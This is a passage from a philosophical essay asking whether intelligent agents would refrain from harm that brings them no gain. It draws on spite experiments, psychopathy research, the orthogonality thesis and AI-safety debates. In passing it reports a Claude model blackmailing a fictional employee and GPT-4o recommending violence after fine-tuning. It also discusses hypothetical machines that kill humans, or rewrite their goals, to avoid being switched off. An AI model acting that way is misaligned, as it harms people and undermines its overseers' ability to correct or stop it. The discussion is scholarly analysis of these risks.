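Fear evidently accounts for most of the destruction in the first-strike games. Striking first protects a player in those games, so it is not gratuitous. Chowdhury's experiment is the closest match to Hume's example of the walker and the gouty toes. More than 400 Americans took part online, and destruction was free. The 11% is the rate of destruction among participants who knew nothing about the other person's income or politics.

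The 11% who destroyed the money may not all have been malicious. Suppose participants could only destroy the money or leave it, and that indifferent people decide by coin toss. Then the same rate could occur if 22% of participants were indifferent and none malicious, or if 11% were malicious and none indifferent. We can't tell from the rate alone which is true, but in either case most participants gave the stranger some weight, or at least behaved as if they did.

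A wish to please the experimenter probably explains less of this behavior than fear does. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, 15.8% destroyed money. When the experimenter could link them to their choices but did not make them report them, 29.8% did. If people destroyed money to please the experimenter, more of them should have done so when they had to report it in person. But the game itself can also suggest what people are supposed to do. When Müller and colleagues described the money as the group's common property, almost nobody destroyed any. Players also destroyed less when they had something else to do, so some may destroy money to pass the time.

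In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases. They found no sign that a preference for publishing dramatic results had inflated the figure. But it is too high as an estimate of how often people harm others for nothing, because it includes long feuds and games with unequal pay.

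The same person may also behave differently in different settings. *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer et al., describes experiments in which people could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, either alone or as members of a group. According to Jeon and Mago, about 4% did so alone and 13% in a group, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. The main reason seems to be that nobody in a group feels individually responsible. People do not become less intelligent when they join a group, so lack of intelligence cannot explain the increase.

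### Cruelty for pleasure or for something to do

Some people say they enjoy hurting others. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, gave 71 psychology students a sadism questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", then had them choose one of four unpleasant jobs. Of the students, 33.8% chose to clean dirty toilets, 12.7% to endure the pain of ice water, 26.8% to help the experimenter kill bugs, and 26.8% to kill the bugs themselves. Those who chose to kill had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a coffee grinder and run it, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs from the blades.

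Students who chose to kill bugs had the highest sadism scores, and among the more sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who did not. Disgust and fear of bugs did not explain the link between sadism and choosing to kill them. But killing bugs got students out of cleaning toilets, and the experimenter had offered it as a legitimate job, so the share who chose it, 26.8%, is not the share who would kill bugs for nothing.

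The second experiment comes closer to that. Another 71 students played a computer game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise. Their supposed opponent always chose not to blast them. Some students could blast the opponent as soon as they won, while others first had to count letters in pages of nonsense text. When blasting was easy, sadistic, psychopathic and narcissistic students all did it more. Only the sadistic students were willing to count letters to do it. The game invited everyone to set a noise level, so a blast that took no effort might reflect curiosity or a wish to play along. Repeatedly doing tedious work to hurt someone who has done no harm is much better evidence of spite, or a negative *w*.

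Bored people can be cruel even without a taste for cruelty. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, by Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, reports nine studies linking boredom with sadism. The British Psychological Society describes one in which 129 people handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle with a coffee grinder and three maggots, each in a named cup. Some watched a 20-minute film of a waterfall and others a documentary about the Alps, and all were free to shred the maggots as they watched. According to the Irish newspaper The Southern Star, 13 people tried to, 12 of whom were watching the waterfall. Those 13 were 10% of all participants, and the 12 were nearly a fifth of the bored group if the two groups were equal in size.

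Pfattheicher and colleagues think that bored people want novelty and excitement, which is close to saying that they are curious. Whether they gain anything from doing harm then depends on what else they could do. Someone who grinds a maggot because nothing else in the cubicle is interesting gains a little relief from boredom. If he had an equally good pastime to hand, the harm would bring him nothing extra. The researchers found that boredom made people low in sadism crueller only when they had no alternatives, whereas it made those already inclined to sadism crueller either way. So most of the cruelty that boredom adds among ordinary people seems to come from indifference to the victim combined with a small reward. However, the victims were maggots, and people who would shred a maggot to pass the time might never treat a person that way.

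### What people with psychopathy understand

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. If people with psychopathy harm others because they don't understand that it is wrong, we might expect a more intelligent being to do better, but if they do understand, the harm has another cause.

In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. He put Turiel's questions about this distinction to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The other patients drew the usual distinction. The psychopaths unexpectedly said that breaches of convention, too, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair suggested that they wanted to show that they had learned society's rules, perhaps to improve their chances of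 release. They were also less likely to explain a wrong by the harm to the victim. Blair's theory is that, from early childhood, most people react to signs of distress by stopping what they are doing, and so learn an aversion to harming others, but that psychopaths lack this reaction.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of misdeeds into those that would be wrong even without a rule against them and those that would not. They told the prisoners in advance how many belonged in each group, which removed the incentive to call everything wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. Some components of psychopathy were associated with poorer sorting, so the result does not rule out a deficit. But it undermines the claim that psychopaths cannot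 tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention. That claim rested on a small sample of people with an obvious motive to make a good impression.

Intelligence also predicted how well the prisoners sorted the misdeeds, as one would expect if intelligence helped people learn the norm. This result does not show whether the more intelligent prisoners cared more. Some philosophers would say that a person who is wholly unmoved does not really judge the act wrong, but he would still know which acts others condemn.

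Dementia sometimes reduces people's concern for others, even after decades of showing it. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Crockett's task to 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 23 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which often changes a person's conduct before it badly affects memory. The two groups scored similarly on a general test of thinking, averaging 19.1 and 20.8 out of 30. Yet the patients with frontotemporal dementia were less averse both to shocking a stranger for money and to taking shocks themselves.

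Across both groups, patients who were less averse to harming others had less empathic concern and more callous traits, according to relatives and others who knew them well. Harm aversion was not reliably related to executive function, which includes abilities such as holding information in mind and switching between tasks. If clear thinking kept people from hurting others, one would expect patients with worse executive function to be less averse to harming them.

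The study cannot rule out such a connection, because with only 43 patients its estimate is compatible with a moderate link as well as with none. The researchers also had to assemble the executive score from parts of a short screening test. Patients who were more willing to harm others were also worse at seeing things from another person's point of view, so some of them may have understood the victim less well. The shocks were imaginary, though the online version of the task suggests that people respond to imaginary shocks much as they do to real ones. The result fits the view that concern for others and general ability can vary independently, but one study of this size cannot establish it.

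### Whether cleverer people are less callous

Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Psychopaths do have some cognitive deficits, such as being slow to give up a response that has begun to bring punishment in certain laboratory tasks. But if Railton's idea holds for intelligence in general, people who score higher on intelligence tests should be noticeably less psychopathic.

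People with psychopathic or similar traits are, on average, only very slightly less intelligent than others. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples in 2013 and found that intelligence was on average unrelated to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). In a larger 2019 meta-analysis, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. At that correlation, a person 15 IQ points above average would be expected to score only 0.07 standard deviations below average on psychopathy, a difference too small to notice. The correlation was somewhat stronger for antisocial personality disorder, at about −0.13, but doctors diagnose that disorder largely from a record of lawbreaking and recklessness, and intelligent people may be better at staying out of trouble.

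Psychopathy scales also measure impulsiveness and dishonesty, so none of these figures directly measures willingness to harm others for nothing. The figures also cover only the human range of intelligence. Indifference might still disappear at some threshold far above that range, but the trend among people gives almost no reason to expect this.

### Scientists under the Nazis

Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis seems to suggest that intelligence makes people less likely to support gratuitous harm. Dung adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. The comparison is unfair, because the groups differed in much more than intelligence. In April 1933 a new law removed most Jewish professors from their posts, so the departure of many scientists doesn't show that insight alone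 would have made them leave. Their non-Jewish colleagues often had Jewish teachers, friends and collaborators, and could find work abroad more easily than a shopkeeper could. Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, left Berlin in 1933, and his case is better evidence for Aaronson's view than that of Einstein, who was Jewish.

Some other physicists are more striking exceptions than Heisenberg, who never joined the Nazi party, though he stayed in Germany and worked on its nuclear programme. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, publicly supported Hitler in 1924, nine years before he came to power. Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the party in 1933.

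Below the level of genius, education did little to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis or taking part in their crimes. Nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far higher share than in the general population. Of the 15 men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Otto Rasch, an SS officer with two doctorates, commanded the unit that directed the shooting of more than 33,000 Jews in two days at Babi Yar, outside Kyiv. At Nuremberg, the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the leading defendants an intelligence test. Their IQs ranged from 106 to 143, all above the average of 100.

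Selection affects these examples too. Stupid men seldom rise to run a state, and an ambitious doctor had more to gain from party membership than a farmhand did. The defendants' scores therefore show that quite intelligent people can take part in mass murder, but not that intelligence makes people worse. A fairer test would compare non-Jewish scientists with other non-Jewish Germans of similar age, class and prospects. Even that would measure support for a movement whose members thought their killing served a purpose, rather than willingness to harm people for nothing.

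## What instrumental reasoning says about harm that brings no gain

Planning skill is useful for almost any purpose, good or bad. The officials at Wannsee were skilled organisers, and the same skill would have helped them run a vaccination campaign. This is the starting point of the main argument against the idea that intelligent beings would share the norm. Its defenders say that intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but does not make it want to spare others. Hume gave the underlying idea its most extreme form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason.

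### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Instrumental reasoning finds the best means to goals that the agent already has.
2. An agent's final goals need not include anyone else's welfare.
3. If they do not, harm to someone else matters to the agent only when it helps or hinders those goals.
4. Some harms do neither.
5. Instrumental reasoning therefore gives such an agent no reason to avoid those harms.

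The premise about instrumental reasoning is a definition, so there is little to dispute in it. The premise that some harms make no difference to the agent needs more care, because a harm that brings no gain can still bring a loss if victims retaliate or witnesses stop trusting the agent. But if Hume's walker is in a dense crowd, where nobody will ever find out who trod on the stranger's toes, he has nothing to lose either. Most of the controversy is about whether a highly intelligent agent could have goals that leave out everyone else.

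The walker may still have a reason to avoid the toes, such as sympathy for the stranger. The conclusion is only that he could not have got that reason by working out the means to his ends.

If an agent cares only about finding prime numbers, instrumental reasoning gives it no reason to harm others when doing so brings no gain, just as it gives it no reason to avoid such harm. Cruelty needs a motive as much as kindness does. Harming someone almost always takes some effort, so an indifferent agent will rarely go out of its way to do it. It will do harm for no gain mainly when the harmful option is exactly as convenient as the harmless one.

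### How the weight on the victim's loss decides the matter

Suppose an act would do the victim a harm *h* of 50, in the same units as the agent's own gain *g*. The agent does the act if its score, *g* − *wh*, is above zero.

| Weight *w* | With no gain | With a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (concern) | Refrains | Harms only if the gain is above 0.05 |
| 0 (indifference) | Does not mind either way | Harms for any gain at all |
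| −0.001 (malice) | Harms, and would pay up to 0.05 to do so | Harms |

The threshold of 0.05 is simply 0.001 × 50, so it depends on how large the agent thinks the victim's loss will be.

Greater intelligence improves the agent's estimates of *g* and *h*. Suppose the agent with a weight of 0.001 at first believes that the victim will lose only 5. It will then do the harm for any gain above 0.005. When it learns that the loss is really 50, it requires a gain above 0.05. The discovery doesn't affect the indifferent agent, which gives the victim's loss zero weight. The malicious agent would now accept a loss of up to 0.05 to do the harm, where before it would have accepted only 0.005. Greater knowledge can also make a malicious agent better at causing harm, as when a torturer studies anatomy to learn about pain.

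A more intelligent agent also sees more options. If it has some concern for others, it can look for a way to get what it wants without hurting anyone. An indifferent agent has no reason to look for one, but it may notice gains from harm that a less intelligent agent would miss, such as the wallet in the stranger's pocket. So as an indifferent agent gets smarter, it may do less gratuitous harm only because more of the harm it does brings it some gain.

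At no point does the calculation produce a value for *w*. The agent has to have one before it can start.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this point about intelligence to all final goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate ever more digits of pi. If the thesis is true, we cannot infer an agent's *w* from its intelligence alone.

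The thesis gets some support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an agent could learn every fact about suffering and still not want to prevent any. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have nothing much like human beliefs and desires, yet still be very good at steering the world towards some outcome.

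He also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which doesn't matter to him at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning. Likewise, if a philosopher showed that indifference to other people's pain is irrational, that would not count against the orthogonality thesis.

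The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom says the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. He guessed that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to make than one with human values. In practice, companies have made the most progress by training machines on human writing, which is full of human values, but this does not affect what is logically possible.

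### Whether such agents could exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a more modest version of the thesis. He argues that the original is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to impress people who would like it to be less capable. Other goals are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal that has neither problem. Neither exception supports the norm, because "count sand and ignore everyone" and "make people suffer" are both simple goals that don't refer to the agent's intelligence.

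Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to maximize whatever reward it receives. No real computer could run AIXI, though one with enormous resources could run approximations of it. The mathematics is the same whether the reward is for curing diseases or for causing them. This proves that high intelligence can be combined with any reward, but the proof relies heavily on defining intelligence as success at getting any reward, which makes the result unsurprising.

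Suppose a being like AIXI, which could not itself exist in our world, had some goal and tried to design a machine that could exist here and pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who says that no intelligent machine could have that goal must therefore say that this designer would fail, that a wealthy society would fail after a million years of trying, and that neither training nor evolution could ever produce such a mind. This is very hard to believe about indifference to strangers, because evolution has already produced some intelligent people with hardly any concern for others.

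Malice is no harder to produce. Armstrong points out that a digital copy of a human brain could presumably have any motive that a human has had, including those of serial killers and of the crowds who enjoyed public executions. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's goals. It might go on ruining a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it. An agent can be this spiteful without reasoning poorly.

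Perhaps such minds are possible but would always come to share the same decent goals as they grew more intelligent. Armstrong thinks this sounds plausible when people talk about "rational beings" but ridiculous when they talk about efficient algorithms. He cites a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. For the claim to hold, an immoral designer who knew about this tendency and did everything possible to block it would have to fail every time.

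He adds that one could build a dangerous agent out of harmless parts. Suppose an "Oracle" only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent machine with a terrible goal could ask it about each of its options and pick the worst. Together they would act as a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) with a terrible goal. A defender of the norm might reply that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle would care about the victims and refuse to answer. That is conceivable, but it means that only those with good intentions could get accurate predictions, and nothing known about prediction suggests this.

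Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. His arguments are strong against the claim that every possible intelligent agent would share the norm, but they provide very little evidence about what proportion would.

### Why an agent would keep a bad goal

Dung explains why an indifferent agent usually would not adopt better goals, even though it could reconsider the ones it has. One example is Bostrom's superintelligence whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It might understand ethics better than any philosopher, but giving up its goal for a morally better one would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change.

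The mathematician Olle Häggström describes the mechanism more exactly in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. While it is still deciding, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and by that standard, keeping its old goal is nearly always better.

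This argument works well against replacing the goal, but it is weaker against adding the norm to it. The norm forbids only harm that brings no gain. If the machine used it only to break ties between options that lead to exactly the same number of paperclips, following it would not lose any paperclips. So the machine has almost no reason to refuse the norm, but it has no reason to adopt it either. Bostrom notes that an agent may delete a part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than its likely importance justifies, so the machine might even have a slight reason to get rid of the norm.

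The same reasoning applies to good goals. An agent that already cares a little about strangers can foresee that it would hurt them more often if it stopped caring, and it does not want that. It therefore has a reason to keep its concern, just as the paperclip machine has a reason to keep its goal of making paperclips. More intelligence would make both of them better at preserving their goals.

There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, who may not care much about children now but expect to love this one for its own sake. An agent might also want to become compassionate, in which case changing would satisfy a goal it already had. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, concentrate on agents that must deal with others. They imagine a paperclip machine that its programmers can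 still switch off. The programmers will not trust a mere promise, so the machine rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what they want, because it can then expect to make more paperclips in the end. For this to work, the others must be able to hurt or help the machine and to see at least some of its goals. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change.

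Humans seem to be a counterexample, since they revise their goals fairly often. One of Dung's replies is that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. If so, much of what looks like a change of final goals is really a change of means. Sympathy may also be one of these drives.

His other reply is that AI systems may differ from people because their goals and abilities come from separate sources. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers specify. They can use almost any reward, if the program receives it often enough to learn from. Some programs trained to play video games have become highly competent at a pointless task, going round in circles forever, because it happened to collect points. Dung admits that this evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks.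 Nobody knows whether designers could choose rewards as freely and still produce a machine that was good at everything, and a system trained in some other way might not have a final goal in the same sense.

### Whether a general intelligence would see the point

Müller and Cannon, who distinguish instrumental from general intelligence, object that this view sets an arbitrary limit on what the machine would realise. Their example is a superintelligent program that wants to win at the board game Go. Those who fear such machines expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently expect it never to realise that stabbing its human opponent would hurt them, and that it should therefore avoid doing so if everything else is equal. This last thought is almost exactly the norm against harming others for no gain.

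Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant would not also examine its own goals. A general, unlike a foot soldier who carries out orders, must keep rethinking what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Häggström replies that the program could consider such thoughts but might reject them as false, since a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. To a program that cares only about Go, "should be avoided" means "leads to fewer wins". If all else is equal, stabbing the opponent doesn't change the number of wins, so the program has no reason to avoid it. If "should" refers instead to a moral code, the program may agree that the code forbids stabbing but see no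 reason to follow it.

He also doubts that any part of intelligence serves no goal. Müller and Cannon's examples fit this view fairly well. The general who abandons a battle already wanted to win the war, and the adult who loses to a child on purpose already wanted the child to be happy. Each gives up a narrow goal for a wider one. A program whose only goal was to win at Go would have no wider goal to turn to.

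Häggström acknowledges a gap in his reply. It assumes that "should" must refer either to the agent's own goals or to a code that the agent can ignore. If there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to obey, most of his argument fails. He doubts that all of this is true but does not claim to have refuted it. He also mentions Armstrong's suggestion that the goals of intelligent agents might drift and settle at certain stable points, more than one but far fewer than all those imaginable. Whether indifference to others is one of those points would then be an empirical question.

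### Whether intelligence and values develop together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen argues that a mind with one arbitrary goal could not be very intelligent, because it would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the particles in the universe. Real life is much less orderly than chess, so a mind that tried to examine how every possible action affects a single goal, such as making paperclips, would never get anything done. Living things avoid this because their values direct their attention to what matters, and Heylighen concludes that intelligence requires a rich set of values.

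Heylighen may well be right that an intelligent agent needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but relevance depends on what the agent is trying to do. A hunter notices tracks and broken twigs because he wants to kill the deer, and he can ignore whether the deer is frightened unless knowing that helps him find it. Chess programs overcame the explosion of possible moves long ago with rules of thumb that served only the goal of winning. Heylighen objects that such rules do not carry over easily to other problems. That is a good reason to expect a generally intelligent agent to have many interests, but they could all serve only its own goals.

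Heylighen's case is stronger for language models, which absorb people's values along with their knowledge by learning to predict human writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly complete the sentence with "wrong" or a similar word. Heylighen says that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never list human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems.

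Learning human values from text makes a model more likely to behave decently by default, but does not guarantee it. Human writing also contains plenty of villains, and a few thousand examples of flawed computer code were enough to make GPT-4o recommend violence. A Claude model blackmailed a fictional employee even though it had absorbed those values from its training text. Both models were still intelligent when they behaved badly. The effect of learning from people does not show that intelligence in general leads to decency, and it would not apply to an intelligent agent that had learned from something else.

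### Whether a slight concern is likely

Even a very small concern for others would be enough to rule out harm that brings no gain, so it matters a good deal whether intelligent agents are likely to have one. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, have argued about this at length. They were debating whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Doing so would bring it some gain, but the size of that gain became central to the debate.

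Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it could use the living things on Earth as well as the sun, even though there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system. An agent with a *w* of zero would only have to consider whether those living things contain more energy than it takes to extract it. Killing people would also stop them from building a rival. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which survive largely because some people like them.

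In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano accepts that complete indifference would be deadly, but he guesses that killing everyone would increase the machine's resources by only between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. When *g* is that small, even a small *wh* can exceed it, so almost any preference about people would determine what the machine does. Humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its income, which is about $100 a year, on many things that bring it little benefit. Christiano's examples include avoiding the deaths of people we mostly don't care about and respecting gods we are fairly sure do not exist.

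Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, has answered that an agent may refuse to give up even a tiny share of what it has. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that a machine that had enclosed the sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's energy by letting the Earth keep its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that the rich are generous, but Arnault would only be declining to give a gift. It would be closer to ask whether he would cut off a town's sunlight to make $77, which very few people would do.

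Soares's main objection is that making a machine care about people even slightly, in a way that would last as it became more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values altogether. "Caring about humans" could mean many things, and most of them might not be good for humans. People who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Similarly, a machine with some fondness for people might replace them with a version it liked better.

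Christiano thinks this makes ordinary consideration sound more exotic than it is. If you try to help someone and they plainly hate what you are doing, you can stop. He adds that human beings are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, and they care slightly about weaker ones, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, including our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. Christiano replies that the length of the list weakens Yudkowsky's case, because if many different things can each produce a little kindness, other minds will probably have been through some of them.

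Most of the causes on Yudkowsky's list are social, however, so they may tend to occur together or not at all. This fits the pattern among animals, whose reluctance to harm others seems to depend more on social life than on intelligence. Training a language model on human writing and rewarding it for being helpful may resemble a few of these causes, but none of them would have shaped a mind that developed alone and learned only from physics.

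Christiano's strongest point is that evolution and machine training both tend to produce a jumble of preferences, and it would be odd if none of them concerned the creatures the agent had dealt with most. This makes a *w* of exactly zero unlikely, but *w* could still be negative. Christiano says that a tiny preference in either direction would be decisive, and he lists AI systems that "may just not like humans very much" among the ways that people could die. Something else has to make *w* positive. In most people, upbringing and sympathy apparently do this, but intelligence has no obvious tendency to push *w* either way.

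### Reasons to spare others without caring about them

An agent that cares about no one may still have reasons not to harm others. It may want to avoid retaliation or protect its reputation. It can also have reasons that do not depend on how anyone responds, such as preserving the information that living things contain. Bostrom notes that in standard models of decision-making, the value of a piece of information is the difference between how well the agent can expect to do with it and without it. This value is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

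Suppose an indifferent agent could crush a rare beetle or step round it with equal ease. If there is one chance in 10,000 that studying the beetle later would lead to a discovery worth 100, the living beetle is worth 0.01 to the agent. Crushing it gains the agent nothing, so the agent steps round it. A human being or a civilisation contains much more that might prove useful. The agent has a stronger reason to leave them intact the more curious it is and the less it already knows.

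Curiosity protects a victim only from some kinds of harm. Stepping on a stranger's gouty toes causes a lot of pain but destroys hardly any information. An agent might also record everything it wanted to know about a beetle and then have no further use for it. Curiosity can even be a reason to cause harm, as when an experimenter shocks an animal to see how it reacts. The shock then serves an aim, so it isn't gratuitous, but it still hurts the animal.

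An agent that is unsure of its own goals could have a broader reason for restraint. Bostrom observes that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are. An agent in that position might think there was a one in a hundred chance that, on reflection, it would give the stranger's pain a weight of 0.001, and that otherwise it would give it none. The expected weight would then be 0.00001, which is enough to make the agent avoid the stranger's toes when it has nothing to gain. This works only if the agent thinks it is more likely to find that it cares about the pain than that it enjoys it. It also doesn't apply to an agent that is certain it wants only paperclips.

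An agent has instrumental reasons to avoid harming others only as long as avoiding harm serves its goal. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. If it found that it could get more by destroying them, it would do so at once. This would not break the norm against harming others for no gain, because the machine would gain digits of pi.

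## Whether an intelligent mind would know that gratuitous harm is wrong, and be moved by it

A machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi might still discover that it is wrong to hurt people. Instrumental reasoning would give it no reason to act on the discovery. But some philosophers think moral knowledge, unlike other knowledge, motivates whoever has it. If they are right, an agent could start out indifferent to its victims and come to care about them just by learning enough.

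Häggström considers this the most promising way to resist his own argument that such a machine would keep its goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he builds on his earlier *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and points out that it takes three claims to make the argument work:

1. There are objective moral truths.
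2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Knowing them compels any such agent to act on them.

He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute all of them. Unless all three are true, his Go program could accept that a moral code forbids stabbing its opponent and still see no reason to obey the code.

Gratuitous harm is the easiest case for this argument. Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torture a person for fun, whereas people disagree about euthanasia and about lying for a good cause, and even a brilliant mind might struggle to find the truth about those. A very weak motive could also be enough to stop an agent from doing harm that brings it no gain. If moral knowledge would not prevent such harm, it is unlikely to prevent harm that benefits the agent.

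### Moral truths that come with the concept of wrongness

Widespread certainty that cruelty is wrong does not show that moral realism is true. Häggström mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the realists' account of morality but is just as certain as they are that one must not stomp on babies. Realists therefore need to explain what makes cruelty wrong, apart from people's strong feelings about it.

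Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, offer such an explanation. They argue that some moral claims are true because of the nature of the concepts in them, and they call these claims the moral fixed points. Here are some of their examples, slightly reworded:

- Recreational slaughter of a fellow person is pro tanto wrong.
- Humiliating people simply for pleasure is pro tanto wrong.
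- Torturing people just because they have inconvenienced you is pro tanto wrong.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
- If it costs nothing to act justly, then other things being equal, one should.

"Pro tanto" means the act is wrong as far as it goes, though something else might outweigh the wrong. The examples about slaughter and humiliation imply that malicious harm is wrong. None of the examples is directly about indifferent harm, such as treading on a stranger's gouty toes because one doesn't care where one steps. But if there is a moral reason to relieve distress when doing so requires very little sacrifice, there is presumably also a reason not to cause it when avoiding it requires none.

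A conceptual truth holds because of what its concepts are. For example, anyone who understands "bachelor" can work out that no bachelor is married. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treat concepts as abstract ways of thinking that exist outside anyone's head and that different thinkers can share. In their view, the concept "wrong" by its nature applies to recreational slaughter, so nobody needs to find a separate fact in the world that makes the slaughter wrong.

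They give four signs that the fixed points are conceptual truths. If the fixed points are true, they could not have been false. Someone who rejected most of them would no longer be talking about morality. People who understand the concepts involved are bewildered when anyone denies a fixed point. Finally, people can know the fixed points just by thinking.

Conceptual truths need not be obvious. Many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. But a mind that was good at analysing concepts should be good at finding such truths, even without a special moral sense. So if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, their argument supports both the claim that there are moral truths and the claim that an intelligent agent can learn them.

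### Beings like us

Stated in full, each fixed point begins with the words "for beings like us, in worlds like ours", and this restriction matters a great deal here. Beings like us are mortal, have bodies, feel pleasure and pain, can make friends and have "some degree of empathy and sympathy". In worlds like ours, nature follows regular laws and people do not pop in and out of existence.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau added the restriction as a precaution. They imagine a world where people who are killed soon regenerate, and suggest that killing someone there might not be even pro tanto wrong. They doubt that recreational slaughter could be harmless in any world, but they do not want their theory to depend on being right about that.

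An intelligent agent might be immortal, have no body and feel no sympathy. If so, the fixed points, taken literally, don't settle whether it would be wrong for this agent to kill people for fun. It could know that human beings must not torture each other, as a spectator can know the rules that bind chess players, and conclude nothing about its own conduct.

However, there is a good case for extending the fixed points to such an agent. The regeneration example changes the victims but not the killer, which suggests that the wrongness depends mainly on what happens to the victim. A person tortured by an immortal machine suffers as much as one tortured by a neighbour. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also say that only rational beings can act wrongly, and a machine might well be one. But they do not argue for this extension, and a philosopher would need to argue for it to show that the norm applies to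 every intelligent agent.

### Whether concepts are enough

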